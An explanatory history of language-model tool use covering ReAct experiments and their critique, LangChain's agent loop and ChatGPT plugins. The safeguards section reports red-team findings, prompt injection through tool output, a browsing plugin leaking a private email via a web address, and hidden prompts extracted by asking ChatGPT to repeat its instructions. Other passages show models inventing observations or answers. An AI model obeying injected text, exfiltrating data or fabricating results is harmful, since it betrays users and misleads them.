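Some ReAct runs ended with the right answer even though the model had made things up. In one run, the question was which of two board games, *San Marco* and *About Time*, came out first. The search for *San Marco* returned a district of Venice, and the search for *About Time* returned nothing. The model then wrote that *About Time* is a 2013 film, so *San Marco* came first, which happened to be correct. Made-up facts or reasoning appeared in 6% of ReAct's correct runs and 14% of the correct runs that used reasoning alone.

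These labels also suggest that ReAct's two-point deficit on HotpotQA is weak evidence that it performs worse than reasoning alone. If correct answers with different wording are counted as right and lucky answers as wrong, ReAct scores roughly 47% and reasoning alone roughly 45%. The samples are too small to show which method is better.

### Household tasks and shopping

The gains were larger in ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated household. A typical task is to put a clean knife on a countertop, and a game can have more than 50 locations and take more than 50 steps. The examples in the prompts contained thoughts only at important points, and the model decided when to write one. Yao and colleagues tested 134 games with six different prompts for each type of task. ReAct won 71% of the games with the best set of prompts and 57% on average, while the best result without thoughts was 45%.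 BUTLER, an agent trained on 100,000 expert runs for each type of task, won 37%.

In the knife game, PaLM without thoughts picked up the knife and tried to clean it in the sink without first walking there. The game replied that nothing happened. PaLM went to another countertop and then repeated the same commands until the end. With ReAct, it picked up the knife, wrote that it next had to go to the sink, went there and completed the task.

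WebShop is a simulated store with 1.18 million real products. With one example in the prompt, ReAct found a product that met every requirement for 40.0% of 500 shopping instructions. The success rate was 30.1% without thoughts, 29.1% for a system trained on human demonstrations, and 59.6% for expert shoppers. One instruction asked for a sixteen-pack of apple cinnamon freeze-dried banana chips for less than $50. Without thoughts, PaLM opened the first search result, a 100-pack in strawberry banana for $85, and bought it. With ReAct, it wrote that this product was the wrong flavor and eventually bought the right one.

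In the thought just before that purchase, however, PaLM mistakenly approved the pack of six, then clicked on the pack of sixteen. A sensible thought followed by a correct action therefore does not prove that the thought led to the action. There is some evidence that thoughts can influence actions. In one failed ALFWorld game, a person deleted a false sentence from one thought and added hints to another, and the model then succeeded.

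### Do the thoughts explain the results?

Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, tested this explanation by changing the worked examples while keeping the games the same. One version moved all the thoughts to the start of each example, as a plan. Another reversed the order of the sentences in the thoughts. A third, the placebo, replaced the thoughts with general encouragement such as "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step by step". Another included failed actions, which show what to avoid but not what to do next. Other versions changed the tasks or the vocabulary in the examples.

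The table gives the percentage of ALFWorld games won. GPT-3.5-Turbo played 134 games per version, and GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus played only 60 because of the cost.

| Examples in the prompt | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ReAct format | 27.6 | 23.3 | 56.6 |
| All reasoning placed first | 46.6 | 43.3 | 50.0 |
| Sentences in reverse order | 28.3 | 30.0 | 50.0 |
| Placebo thoughts | 30.0 | 36.6 | 30.0 |
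| Failed actions | 43.3 | 50.0 | 53.3 |
| Synonyms for objects and places | 1.6 | 13.3 | 50.0 |
| Both examples from another type of task | 1.6 | 0 | 6.6 |

The two OpenAI models in the table did considerably better when all the reasoning came at the start than when it alternated with actions, and neither did worse when the thoughts were meaningless. *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025), the journal version of the critique, added a test without any thoughts. A later version of GPT-4 won 70.0% of its games without thoughts and only 26.7% with ReAct.

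Thoughts could even lead a model away from a solution. In one game, the task was to put a pencil on a shelf. The model had the pencil, but it wrote that shelf 1 was empty and that it therefore needed to find another shelf. It then rejected shelf 2 because it held a mug. After several more thoughts like these, the model considered leaving the pencil on a desk, and lost the game.

Success depended most on whether the examples showed the same type of task as the game. ALFWorld has six types, such as heating an object or putting two objects somewhere. Although these types share up to 80% of their actions, no model won more than 7% of its games when both examples came from another type. GPT-3.5-Instruct, a fourth model in the study, fell from 52% to 9% when the examples showed how to put away one object and the game required two. Writing all the reasoning first did not remove this dependence,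 and GPT-3.5-Turbo still fell from 46.6% to 10.4%.

The few-shot prompt thus gave the model a nearly complete solution to follow, not just a format. The models of 2022 to 2024 had trouble adapting that solution, just as rewording a sum had been enough to disrupt the few-shot prompt tested by Karpas and colleagues. Yao and colleagues' results therefore depended on someone sorting the games by type and choosing matching examples. A prompt with one example of every type worked about as well as the original for the models in the table, but it was too long for GPT-3.5-Instruct's context window. Nobody could write such a prompt for an assistant that has to handle any request.

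Verma and colleagues went further than the data when they concluded that the models were imitating the nearest example instead of reasoning. Claude 3 Opus did better with the original ReAct format than with any other placement or content of the thoughts. Its lead over reasoning first was only four games out of 60, which could easily be chance, but it solved 16 fewer games with placebo thoughts. The content of the thoughts also mattered for PaLM, whose best result fell from 71% to 53% when Yao and colleagues limited the thoughts to stating the goal and the current subgoal.

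A formatting problem may partly explain the low scores. GPT-4 won only 23.3% of the ALFWorld games, which is odd because GPT-3 had won 78.4% in Yao and colleagues' own test. Bhambri and colleagues report that GPT-4o won none, with or without thoughts, because it added explanations to its commands and the game could not parse them. Chat models learn to explain themselves, so the others may have lost some games for similar reasons. The journal version also covers WebShop, but no model succeeded more than 8% of the time there with any prompt, so those results are of little use for comparison.

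The critique also does not challenge the question-answering results, because it did not test them. In ALFWorld, the household changes only when the agent acts, and a general plan (find the object, take it, put it in place) can be written at the start. In the question about the Colorado orogeny, the model learns what to search for next only from the previous result. Reasoning between tool calls is more likely to be necessary for such questions, although the gain of about two points over actions alone is modest evidence for this.

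### Reasoning trained into tool use

Yao and colleagues had already found a way to avoid putting examples in the prompt. On the smaller versions of PaLM, with 8 and 62 billion parameters, ReAct prompting worked badly and came last of the four methods tested on HotpotQA. When they fine-tuned these models on 3,000 runs in which the 540-billion model had reached the right answer, ReAct came first. The fine-tuned 8-billion model beat every prompting method on the 62-billion model, and the fine-tuned 62-billion model beat every prompting method on the 540-billion model. Fine-tuning on answers alone helped much less, probably because it taught the models to memorize facts rather than look them up.

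By 2025 developers were using reinforcement learning to teach models to alternate reasoning and action, rewarding a model for its own successful runs instead of training it to copy someone else's. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Ye, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) starts training with a few worked examples in the prompt and gradually removes them. The model earns a reward for a correct answer and the right format, and loses part of that reward if it leaves out the reasoning or never searches. The training ignores the text of the search results, since the model did not write it. By the end, the model reasons and searches without any examples.

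A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way answered 42.6% of HotpotQA questions correctly, against 27.4% for ReAct on a model 77 times its size. The figures are not directly comparable, because the newer model had Google results instead of five sentences from a Wikipedia page. Most of the improvement seems to come from the training, since the same model scored 18.3% when it answered directly and 18.7% with Search-o1, a method that adds searching without further training. A model like this no longer depends on how well the examples in its prompt match the task, which was the main weakness Verma and colleagues found, but it may still depend on how well its training tasks match.

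Commercial models also began to alternate reasoning and tool calls, usually under the name interleaved thinking. MacStories' *On MiniMax M2 and LLMs with Interleaved Thinking Steps* credits Anthropic with pioneering this in Claude Sonnet 4, which came out in May 2025. According to *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026), reasoning models inside ReAct-style agents produce reasoning at every step before they call a tool. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), on models from the Chinese company MiniMax, describes a run as a repeating sequence of reasoning, action and observation:

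```
(r_1, a_1, o_1, r_2, a_2, o_2, ..., r_T, a_T, o_T)
```

This is the ReAct sequence with a separate letter for the thoughts. In ReAct, the thoughts stayed in the prompt automatically because everything was one continuous text. Newer interfaces return the reasoning separately, so an application can easily leave it out of the next request. MiniMax (2025) complained that many applications did this, partly because OpenAI's widely used Chat Completions interface had no way to send the reasoning back.

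The company measured how its M2 model performed with and without its earlier reasoning in the context. On Tau², a test of customer service with tools, M2 scored 87 with the reasoning and 64 without it. On BrowseComp, a set of difficult web searches, it scored 44.0 and 31.4. The difference was only 2.2 points on SWE-bench Verified, which consists of repairs to real software. *DeepTool* (2026), which describes another system, found that keeping the reasoning helped on all seven of its tests. These comparisons show that a model which reasons between tool calls should be able to see its earlier reasoning. They don't show how it would do without any reasoning, and M2's scores may have dropped partly because it was built to work with a complete history.

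Two experiments from 2026 tested the effect of reasoning and got opposite results. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* removed a "think" tool, a private place for the model to write notes, from an agent that solves grid puzzles. The share of puzzles solved within two attempts fell by 5.75 percentage points, to 51.75%, and the cost per puzzle fell by 32%. The experiment does not show whether the agent had benefited from the separate place for notes or from writing more text.

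*ToolSearcher* (2026) tested models on selecting the right tools for a request from a large collection. Three Qwen models did worse with their built-in thinking mode switched on. Their scores, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missing and unnecessary tools, fell from 0.443 to 0.392, from 0.423 to 0.388 and from 0.461 to 0.268. Reasoning before a tool call is now standard, but whether it improves the call still depends on the task and on what the model was trained to do.

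## LangChain and the general-purpose agent loop

The ReAct prompts contained complete runs that researchers had written by hand for one type of task. In October 2022, the machine learning engineer Harrison Chase released LangChain, a Python library that turned the ReAct format into a template for any question and any set of tools. LangChain became the best-known agent framework, a library that supplies a ready-made prompt, parser, tools and loop.

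### A side project

In August and September 2022, Chase was about to leave his job and went to meetups where people talked about what they were building with language models. In a 2023 Latent Space podcast interview, *The Point of LangChain*, he recalls noticing that many of their projects had the same components. These people were founding startups, so he could not use their code and took his patterns from open-source projects and research papers. He built and launched the first version of LangChain between October 16 and 25. Chase (2025) writes in *Reflections on Three Years of Building LangChain* that it was about 800 lines long.

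LangChain's original tagline was to "connect LLMs [large language models] to external sources of computation and data" (Chase, 2024, *LangChain's Second Birthday*). The first version came with three ready-made programs, including Self-Ask with a search engine and NatBot. Nat Friedman, a former head of GitHub, used NatBot to have GPT-3 operate a web browser and book a table for dinner. The blogger Matt Webb counted about 100 lines of Python and another 100 lines of plain English in Friedman's program (Webb, 2023, *The surprising ease and effectiveness of AI in a loop*).

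The third program, LLM Math, used Goodside's math prompt and ran the model's Python code automatically. LangChain's description of its first release, *Building applications with LLMs through composability*, includes the example question "How many integers from 0 to 99 are divisible by 8?"

LangChain added agents in November 2022, and LLM Math became their calculator. A call to this tool could include a second call to the model. In the *MRKL* example from LangChain's documentation, the agent sends `25^0.43` to the calculator, the second model call translates it into `math.pow(25, 0.43)`, and Python returns 3.991. The translation was necessary because Python does not use the caret for powers, so the original expression would have caused an error. But it required an extra model call, and running code that a model had written later proved to be a security problem.

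### Inside the zero-shot agent

Most of LangChain's early examples used an agent called `zero-shot-react-description`. As the name indicates, the prompt was zero-shot, the format came from ReAct, and the model chose tools by their descriptions. A comment in LangChain's source code describes the agent as an attempt to implement MRKL systems. Karpas and colleagues had proposed a specially trained router for MRKL, but in LangChain's agent the general-purpose model did the routing.

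Leaving out the examples made the template reusable, but it also left the model without nearly complete solutions to similar tasks. Verma and colleagues later found that ReAct's success in household tasks depended on such solutions.

With a search engine and a calculator as its tools, the prompt looks like this, in slightly reworded form:

```
Answer the question below. You can use these tools:

search: a search engine, for questions about current events
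calculator: works out a mathematical expression

Use this format:

Question: the question to answer
Thought: what to do next
Action: one of [search, calculator]
Action Input: what to send to the tool
Observation: the tool's result
(repeat these four steps as often as necessary)
Thought: I now know the final answer
Final Answer: the answer

Begin!

Question: {question}
Thought:{earlier steps}
```

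The model receives only a tool's name and description, not the function behind it. A vague description can lead the model to choose the wrong tool or none. The library will not create this agent if a tool has no description.

Generation halts at the stop sequence, a line break followed by "Observation:". The parser then searches the output for "Final Answer:" and, if it finds that label, returns the text after it to the user. Otherwise it applies a regular expression, which is a pattern for matching text:

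```
Action: (.*?)[\n]*Action Input: (.*)
```

The first pair of brackets captures the name of the tool. The second captures everything up to the end of the output, so any explanation the model adds after the input also goes to the tool. If the model writes an action and a final answer together, the tool never runs. If one of the two action labels is missing, the parser raises the error "Could not parse LLM output" and the run ends. Until LangChain loosened the pattern, a line break instead of a space after "Action Input:" also caused this error.

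LangChain calls the harness the executor. Before each new call to the model, the executor joins the earlier outputs and observations into one text, the scratchpad, and adds "Thought:" for the model to continue from. If the model names a tool that doesn't exist, the executor returns an error message as the observation and lets the model try again.

By default, the executor stops after 15 steps. LangChain's *Max Iterations* demonstrates the limit with a prompt meant to trap the agent, which presents a nonexistent tool called Jester as the only one available. According to the prompt, Jester must be called three times before it works, and anyone who says it isn't valid is lying. The model called Jester, received an error, and called it again before a two-step limit stopped it. The error message mistakenly identified the input, "foo", as the invalid tool. Developers could also have the executor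 ask the model for a final answer when it reached the limit. In this example, the model answered that Jester was the tool to use.

### One question in four calls

LangChain's *Logging and tracing* records a complete run for a question in two parts: who is the actor Olivia Wilde's boyfriend, and what is his current age raised to the power of 0.23? In the blocks below, `[prompt]` stands for the template with the tools and the question filled in, and the rest is slightly reworded. The first call reads only the prompt. After the first search, the text is:

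```
[prompt]
Thought: I need his name first, and then his age to the power of 0.23.
Action: search
Action Input: "Olivia Wilde boyfriend"
Observation: Wilde and the singer Harry Styles became a couple in
January 2021. They separated in November 2022.
Thought:
```

The second call reads all of this, and the model asks for the age:

```
[prompt]
Thought: I need his name first, and then his age to the power of 0.23.
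Action: search
Action Input: "Olivia Wilde boyfriend"
Observation: Wilde and the singer Harry Styles became a couple in
January 2021. They separated in November 2022.
Thought: Next I need to know how old Styles is.
Action: search
Action Input: "Harry Styles age"
Observation: 29 years
Thought:
```

The third call produces the calculation, and the fourth produces the answer:

```
[prompt]
Thought: I need his name first, and then his age to the power of 0.23.
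Action: search
Action Input: "Olivia Wilde boyfriend"
Observation: Wilde and the singer Harry Styles became a couple in
January 2021. They separated in November 2022.
Thought: Next I need to know how old Styles is.
Action: search
Action Input: "Harry Styles age"
Observation: 29 years
Thought: Now I can do the calculation.
Action: calculator
Action Input: 29^0.23
Observation: 2.169
Thought: I now know the final answer.
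Final Answer: Styles is Wilde's boyfriend, and the result is 2.169.
```

The arithmetic is correct, but the answer is wrong because, according to the first observation, the couple had separated. The model used only the name from that search result. The same thing happened in LangChain's *Agent Benchmarking*, in a question about the singer Dua Lipa. The search returned an article about a relationship that had ended in 2019, and the agent used the former partner's age, answering 4.67 instead of 4.94. Both runs followed the format correctly, but the executor has no step that checks whether an observation answers the question.

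The wording of a question also affected how well the agent worked. In an earlier version of the Wilde example, the agent kept trying to do the math before it had looked up the age. LangChain's *Refine Olivia Wilde's boyfriend example prompt to work better* fixed this by rewording the question to ask for the age first and then for "that number" raised to the power. The Scott Logic developer who had rebuilt the loop in JavaScript often had to rephrase questions too, both in that version and in LangChain itself. In *Re Implementing LangChain in 100 Lines of Code*, the developer described the library as an abstraction over prompts that is "a little leaky in places".

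### What the loop costs

The table gives the number of tokens in each of the four calls in the Wilde example.

| Call | Tokens read | Tokens written | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 220 | 39 | search for the boyfriend |
| 2 | 296 | 23 | search for his age |
| 3 | 329 | 26 | calculator |
| 4 | 371 | 39 | final answer |
| Total | 1,216 | 127 | |

The finished text is 410 tokens long, but the model read 1,216 tokens to produce it because the executor resent the whole text so far with each call. The model calls took 13.4 of the run's 14.9 seconds.

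Suppose that a template takes 300 tokens and every step adds 150. Five calls then read 300, 450, 600, 750 and 900 tokens, or 3,000 in all. For a template of *p* tokens, *s* tokens per step and *n* calls, the total is

```
tokens read = n × p + s × n(n − 1) / 2
```

The first term is the template, which the executor sends *n* times. The second is the growing record of earlier steps. The executor resends the text from the first step in *n* − 1 later calls, the text from the second in *n* − 2, and so on. For 15 calls the total is 20,250 tokens, nearly seven times the total for five, and the second term makes up more than three quarters of it. The total excludes the model's output and any model calls inside a tool such as LLM Math.

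In March 2023 OpenAI gave developers access to the model behind ChatGPT at a tenth of the price of GPT-3. Webb pointed out that this mattered especially for agent loops, which need several calls to answer one question. Processing the 3,000 tokens in the five-call example now cost as much as processing the 300-token template once at the old price.

LangChain's popularity grew quickly after the price cut. It also had a head start with chatbots because OpenAI's earlier interface took a single text. Latent Space notes that developers had to join a conversation's messages into that text, which LangChain did for them. Max Woolf (minimaxir, 2023) reports that the company raised $10 million and then another $20–25 million at a $200 million valuation, with no revenue.

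### A few dozen lines of Python

When Webb first tried LangChain, it worked so well that he suspected a complicated mechanism behind it. He spent half a day reading LangChain's source code and the ReAct paper but found no such mechanism. The best explanation he could find was a prompt of a few dozen lines that demonstrated the loop.

Adding a tool took little code as well. Webb describes a program by Geoffrey Litt that answers basketball questions, using about ten lines of code to connect the model to Statmuse, a sports database. The agent took three rounds to work out that the Boston Celtics were allowing 7.4% more points per game than in the previous season. In another run, the agent queried Statmuse for the best player. Statmuse returned a message that the meaning of "best" was unclear and suggested a more factual question, so the agent searched for the highest scorer instead. Litt did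 not have to program this recovery, because the program added the message to the prompt like any other observation.

On March 17, 2023, Willison published a version without LangChain in *A simple Python implementation of the ReAct pattern for LLMs*. It had three tools: a Wikipedia search, a search of Willison's blog and a calculator. The model requests a tool with a line such as "Action: wikipedia: England" and then writes "PAUSE". A regular expression finds the request, and the program sends the result back to the model as the next message, for at most five turns. If the program finds no request, it treats the run as finished, so a badly formatted tool call ends the run without the error that LangChain would have raised.

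Willison's program has no stop sequence, so only the instruction to write "PAUSE" keeps the model from inventing an observation. In one sample run, the model was asked whether Willison had been to Madagascar, and the blog search returned a post about adding a pirate museum in Antananarivo to a website about small museums. The model invented an observation anyway, in which Willison had visited the museum, and answered yes. That may well be true, but the search result mentions only adding the museum to the website. Willison called the examples "very cherry-picked" and the program not very robust.

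### Was a framework worth having?

Since the loop was so easy to write, the case for using LangChain depended on what else the library provided. It had ready-made connections to language models, search engines, databases and document formats, and later to ChatGPT plugins. A developer could start with a common application, such as answering questions about a set of documents, in about five lines of code. By Chase's count, LangChain supported about three model providers at launch and two years later supported more than 70, with over 700 integrations in total.

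Some developers doubted early on that LangChain was worth adopting. In February 2023, Linus Lee wrote in *Updates on 2023/2/28* (thesephist, 2023) that he had not found it or any similar tool appealing enough to use. Woolf published the most detailed criticism that July, after trying to build a recipe chatbot for BuzzFeed with LangChain. He wanted the bot to talk like a whimsical television chef and begin with a food pun. When he passed these instructions to the agent, LangChain dropped them without an error message because they belonged in a different parameter.

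Once Woolf set the right parameter, the model greeted the user in character, but the program crashed. LangChain's agent for chat models required every reply to be in JSON, including the final answer, but enforced this only through instructions in the prompt. The model had followed Woolf's conflicting instructions instead and written an ordinary greeting, which the parser could not read. Woolf had to search LangChain's source code to find the JSON instructions.

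Woolf spent a month on LangChain, then went back to a simpler ReAct loop, which he says immediately gave better and more accurate conversations. He also objected that LangChain's long prompts raised costs and that its integrations tied developers to the library. He later released a competing library, simpleaichat.

Octomind, a company whose agents write and repair software tests, used LangChain in production for more than a year before removing it in 2024. According to Octomind's *why we no longer use LangChain for building our AI agents*, the library was helpful while the company's needs were simple. The problems began when Octomind wanted agents that could start other agents, and a set of tools that could change during a run. LangChain had no way to observe an agent's state from outside, so the company had to scale back its plans. The team eventually spent as much time understanding and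 debugging LangChain as building features. A Microsoft developer who had strongly recommended LangChain in early 2023 withdrew that unqualified endorsement in a company blog post (Microsoft, 2024).

Woolf and Octomind describe the same difficulty, though these are reports from individual users, without controlled comparisons. Most of an agent's behavior depends on the exact text given to the model, and LangChain hid much of that text. This saved work when the default prompt suited the task, but otherwise developers had to understand the framework as well as the model.

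Chase accepted much of the criticism. In the Latent Space interview, he said that anyone who only wants to call a model's API should do so directly, and defended LangChain mainly as a standard interface that makes it easy to switch models. When one of the hosts objected that prompts don't transfer between models, Chase conceded the point. He also agreed that prompts and data were major problems, made worse when developers can't see what is happening inside an agent. In July 2023, the company launched LangSmith, a separate product that lets developers inspect what goes into each model call.

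According to Chase, the company could fix hidden prompts and outdated documentation, but the demand for more control was harder to meet. The functions that made LangChain easy to start with got in the way of people who wanted to customize it. The company therefore began work on LangGraph in the summer of 2023 and launched it in early 2024. LangGraph has no hidden prompts, and developers can lay out anything from a fixed sequence of steps to an agent that chooses its own. It also tracks a run's state and can pause the run for human input. However, it took longer to learn.

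In April 2025, Chase made an argument close to that of his critics. He wrote in *How to think about agent frameworks* (Chase, 2025) that the hard part of building a reliable agent is giving the model the right context at each step, and that ready-made agents often make this harder. LangChain 1.0, released that October, is a rewrite based on LangGraph. It centers on the tool-calling loop and lets developers add their own code, called middleware, to control what the model reads.

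In the LangChain post *On Agent Frameworks and Agent Observability*, Chase (2026) still considers frameworks useful, but only if they change as fast as the models do. He argues that the criticism was hard to reconcile with actual usage, because most teams needed a way to work faster. LangChain had 80 million downloads a month in October 2025, which is evidence that developers wanted such a library, but not that it improved their products. The old executor is still available in a separate package, `langchain-classic`. Its default limit is 15 steps, the same as in early 2023 (LangChain, *max_iterations*).

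## ChatGPT plugins: how they worked and how they compared with agent loops

In early 2023, anyone who wanted a language model to use tools had to write or adapt a program. On March 23, OpenAI announced plugins, which built the same cycle of request and result into ChatGPT and let users switch on a tool from a menu. *ChatGPT plugins* (OpenAI, 2023) gave two familiar reasons for adding tools, that a language model learns only from its training data and that it can only output text.

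### The first plugins

Twelve companies supplied the first third-party plugins: Expedia and Kayak (travel searches), OpenTable (restaurant reservations), Instacart (groceries), Klarna and Shopify (other shopping), FiscalNote (legal and political data), Milo (help for parents), Slack (workplace chat), Speak (language lessons), Wolfram (computation and reference data) and Zapier (connections to thousands of other apps).

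OpenAI hosted two more plugins itself, a web browser and a code interpreter. The browser searched with Bing, read pages as text and cited the sites it used. The code interpreter ran Python in a session that stayed open during the conversation, so later code could build on earlier results. Unlike the model in PAL, ChatGPT could read the output and write more code. Users could also upload files and download the output. In its first user studies, OpenAI found the interpreter especially useful for math problems, data analysis and converting files.

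OpenAI also released the code for a retrieval plugin, which any developer could run to let ChatGPT search a private collection of files, notes or emails. The plugin converted each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings got similar numbers. It converted each question the same way, found the passages with the closest embeddings and added them to the conversation.

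A small number of developers and paying subscribers from a waitlist got access first. *Exploring ChatGPT App Ecosystem* (Yan, Wan and colleagues, 2024) reports that all ChatGPT Plus subscribers got plugins in May 2023. The plugin store stopped accepting new entries that November, and Yan and colleagues then counted 1,038 plugins in it.

### Two files and an API

Simon Willison had a plugin working the day after the launch. Willison (2023), in *I built a ChatGPT plugin to answer questions about data*, describes connecting ChatGPT to Datasette, his open-source program for publishing databases on the web. Datasette already had a web API that accepted queries in SQL, the standard language for databases, so he only had to add two files, a manifest and an OpenAPI specification.

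The manifest is a small JSON file called `ai-plugin.json`, at a fixed location on the service's own domain. Willison's contained roughly the following, here without the JSON punctuation:

```
name_for_human:         Query datasette.io
description_for_human:  Run SQL on Datasette's data
name_for_model:         datasette_io
description_for_model:  Run SQLite queries on a Datasette database.
                        PRAGMA statements don't work. To see the
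                        tables, query sqlite_master.
auth:                   none
api:                    [address of the OpenAPI specification]
```

The description for humans appears in the plugin store, while the description for the model is a prompt. In his prompt, Willison repeatedly warned against using PRAGMA, a type of command that Datasette does not accept, because ChatGPT kept trying to use it. He later suspected that ChatGPT had not been rereading the file after his changes, so he may not have needed all the warnings.

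The OpenAPI specification is a standard machine-readable description of a web service's endpoints (addresses that each accept one kind of request) and their parameters and responses. Willison's listed a single endpoint, `query`, with one parameter for the SQL and another for the shape of the result. He had never used the format and had ChatGPT write the first version.

Developers could choose which parts of an API a plugin exposed. *Getting started 快速开始*, a bilingual copy of OpenAI's documentation, gives the example of a social media company that lets the model read posts but leaves out the endpoint for writing comments, to reduce the chance of spam.

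### From specification to prompt

When a user enabled a plugin, OpenAI added a compact description of it to the conversation in a message the user could not see. According to OpenAI's documentation, quoted in the forum thread *Where is the compact description of your plugin sourced from*, this message contained the plugin's description, endpoints and examples. The exact format is known from developers' observations.

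The most careful account comes from a plugin developer, Brian, in *How are the ai-plugin.json and OpenAPI spec converted*. He filled every field of a test plugin with a placeholder in capital letters and checked which placeholders appeared under "Prompt for ChatGPT" in ChatGPT's developer tools. The text resembled TypeScript, a version of the programming language JavaScript in which programmers declare what kind of data each value holds. By Brian's rules, Willison's plugin would have become something like this:

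```
// Run SQLite queries on a Datasette database. PRAGMA ...
namespace datasette_io {

// Takes a SQLite query and returns JSON.
type query = (_: {
  // The SQL to run
  sql: string,
  // The shape of the result
  _shape: "array",
}) => any;

}
```

The lines starting with two slashes are the developer's descriptions, and the rest gives the endpoint's name and parameters. The word `any` at the end means the reply could have any form. In Brian's test, the prompt never included the descriptions of the reply, so the model had no information about the reply's format until it arrived.

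According to the *Getting started* documentation, ChatGPT used the general description at the top of the OpenAPI specification to decide whether a plugin was relevant, but in Brian's test that description did not appear in the prompt.

A collection of ChatGPT's hidden prompts from October 2023, *ChatGTP 自体の system prompt まとめ*, contains the same format for several real plugins, including one for the Japanese restaurant site Tabelog. The collector got these texts by asking ChatGPT to repeat its instructions, and warned that they might not be genuine. But they match what Brian saw in the developer tools, and ChatGPT is unlikely to have invented the same unusual layout.

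According to *Getting started*, the description for the model could have up to 8,000 characters, a limit OpenAI planned to reduce, and the description of an endpoint or parameter could have up to 200, though Brian found that 300 worked. Developers also reported a limit of three active plugins per conversation. Rickard (2023), in *The ChatGPT Plugin Specification*, guessed that this limit existed because the descriptions took up space in the prompt, and Brian made a similar guess.

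At about four characters per token, a description of the maximum length takes 2,000 tokens, and three take 6,000. The standard version of GPT-4 had a context window of 8,192 tokens, so three such descriptions would have filled most of it before the user typed anything. Brian had not seen any such problems, presumably because few developers wrote descriptions that long.

### One call from question to answer

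Willison asked ChatGPT which plugins for Datasette were the most popular. The model compared the question with the description in its prompt, chose his plugin and wrote the parameters for a request. In shortened form, they were:

```
{ "sql": "SELECT name, stargazers_count FROM plugins
          ORDER BY stargazers_count DESC LIMIT 5",
  "_shape": "array" }
```

The question did not say how to measure popularity, and the model chose the number of stars on GitHub, the site that hosts the code. OpenAI's software sent the request to Willison's server, which ran the query and returned JSON:

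```
[ { "name": "datasette-dashboards", "stargazers_count": 84 },
  { "name": "dogsheep-beta", "stargazers_count": 78 },
  ... ]
```

The model then read the reply and turned it into a numbered list. ChatGPT displayed only this list and a label with the plugin's name, but users could click an arrow to see the request and the reply. OpenAI asked developers to return plain data, as in this reply, and leave the wording to ChatGPT.

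Yan and colleagues confirmed the order of events by building a test plugin and recording the traffic to their server. The recordings show what the server received, but not what the model read. *LLM Platform Security* (Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner, 2023) adds that a request could include information the user had not typed, such as their country and state.

ChatGPT could call a plugin more than once to answer a question. In *ChatGPT Gets Its “Wolfram Superpowers”!*, Wolfram (2023) describes ChatGPT making two calls to compare the current temperatures in Timbuktu and New York, one for each city. When a query about the size of Mercury returned a result for the wrong Mercury, ChatGPT wrote a new query. The Wolfram plugin also accepted code in Wolfram Language. If the code produced errors, ChatGPT could rewrite it and try again.

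ChatGPT sometimes failed to call a plugin that could have helped. When Stephen Wolfram typed in a string of letters, ChatGPT guessed that it was a DNA sequence but did not use the plugin until he told it to. ChatGPT also did not always follow the company's instructions, occasionally using a style of variable name that they prohibited in capital letters.

Worse, in a couple of cases ChatGPT looked something up in Willison's database and then made up an answer. This seemed to happen when a query returned a lot of text, and Willison suspected that ChatGPT was cutting the text to fit its context window and inventing the missing part. This is plausible, because OpenAI's published limits let a plugin return up to 100,000 characters, or about 25,000 tokens, which is three times the standard GPT-4 window.

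### OpenAI's safeguards

Before launch, OpenAI had testers inside and outside the company try to misuse plugins. They found plugins without safeguards could send fraudulent emails and spam, bypass safety restrictions, or misuse the information they received. Plugins could also carry out prompt injection, in which a tool's output contains text that the model wrongly treats as an instruction.

The browser could therefore make only GET requests, which programs normally use to fetch pages. It could not submit forms to place an order or post a comment. Nakano and colleagues had relied on much the same restriction to keep WebGPT safe. OpenAI noted that the restriction reduced the risks without eliminating them. A web address can still carry information out. In May, Willison (2023) reported an attack in which a third-party browsing plugin sent out the contents of a private email this way.

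The code interpreter had no internet access. OpenAI's main concern was that code written by the model could have unintended effects elsewhere, so it ran the code in a sandbox behind a firewall and limited the resources each session could use. The company acknowledged that this made the tool less useful but considered it the right initial compromise. LangChain's LLM Math, by contrast, ran the model's code on whatever computer the developer was using.

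The retrieval plugin could read but not change anything, so its main risk was to privacy. OpenAI told developers to add only documents they had the right to share with the plugin's users.

Other companies ran their plugins on their own servers, so OpenAI had to control those plugins through rules and a review process. Iqbal and colleagues list the main rules. Plugins had to use encrypted connections, could communicate only with their own root domain, and needed a login if they acted on a user's behalf. Developers also had to add a confirmation step for requests that might change a user's data, such as POST requests, which programs normally use to submit data.

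A request's HTTP method is only a rough guide to what the request does. Kayak's flight search used POST, although a search changes nothing, and a careless developer can make a GET request delete a file. In 2026 OpenAI again offers plugins, though these are now packages of instructions, MCP servers and optional interfaces. OpenAI requires developers to label what each tool in them does, including whether it only reads data and whether it can be destructive.

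Users had to install a plugin and enable it for a conversation before ChatGPT could call it. The model then decided when to use it, based on descriptions written by companies that wanted customers. *Getting started* told developers not to write descriptions that encouraged ChatGPT to use a plugin when the user had not asked for that kind of service. Its example of a bad description was one for a to-do list plugin that offered its services whenever the user mentioned a task.

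OpenAI also presented the gradual release as a safeguard, because it could study how people used plugins before giving more people access. This control was weak at first. Tsai (2023), in *ChatGPT Plug-ins*, quotes a security researcher who found more than 80 unreleased plugins within about a day of the launch and could use them because only the software on the user's computer checked for permission.

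### A sandbox next to Zapier

The day after the launch, the AI safety researcher davidad (2023) pointed out an apparent contradiction. OpenAI had disconnected the Python sandbox from the internet for safety, but had also partnered with Zapier to let ChatGPT carry out more than 50,000 actions across 5,000 apps.

OpenAI's announcement describes third-party plugins as the safety-first way to connect a model to the outside world, so OpenAI intended the model to act through them instead of through arbitrary code. A restaurant plugin could make only the few requests in its specification, whereas a Python program with internet access could send any request to any address.

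This works less well for Zapier, whose purpose is to operate other companies' software. Zapier had its own controls, which co-founder Mike Knoop explained in an interview (Asplund, *Mike Knoop, co-founder of Zapier, on Zapier's LLM-powered future*). Users chose which actions ChatGPT could take and could fix some of the details in advance. For example, they could let the model write a Slack message but not choose the channel. Users who did not trust it to send email could allow only drafts. Zapier's interface could also show a preview of an action before carrying it out.

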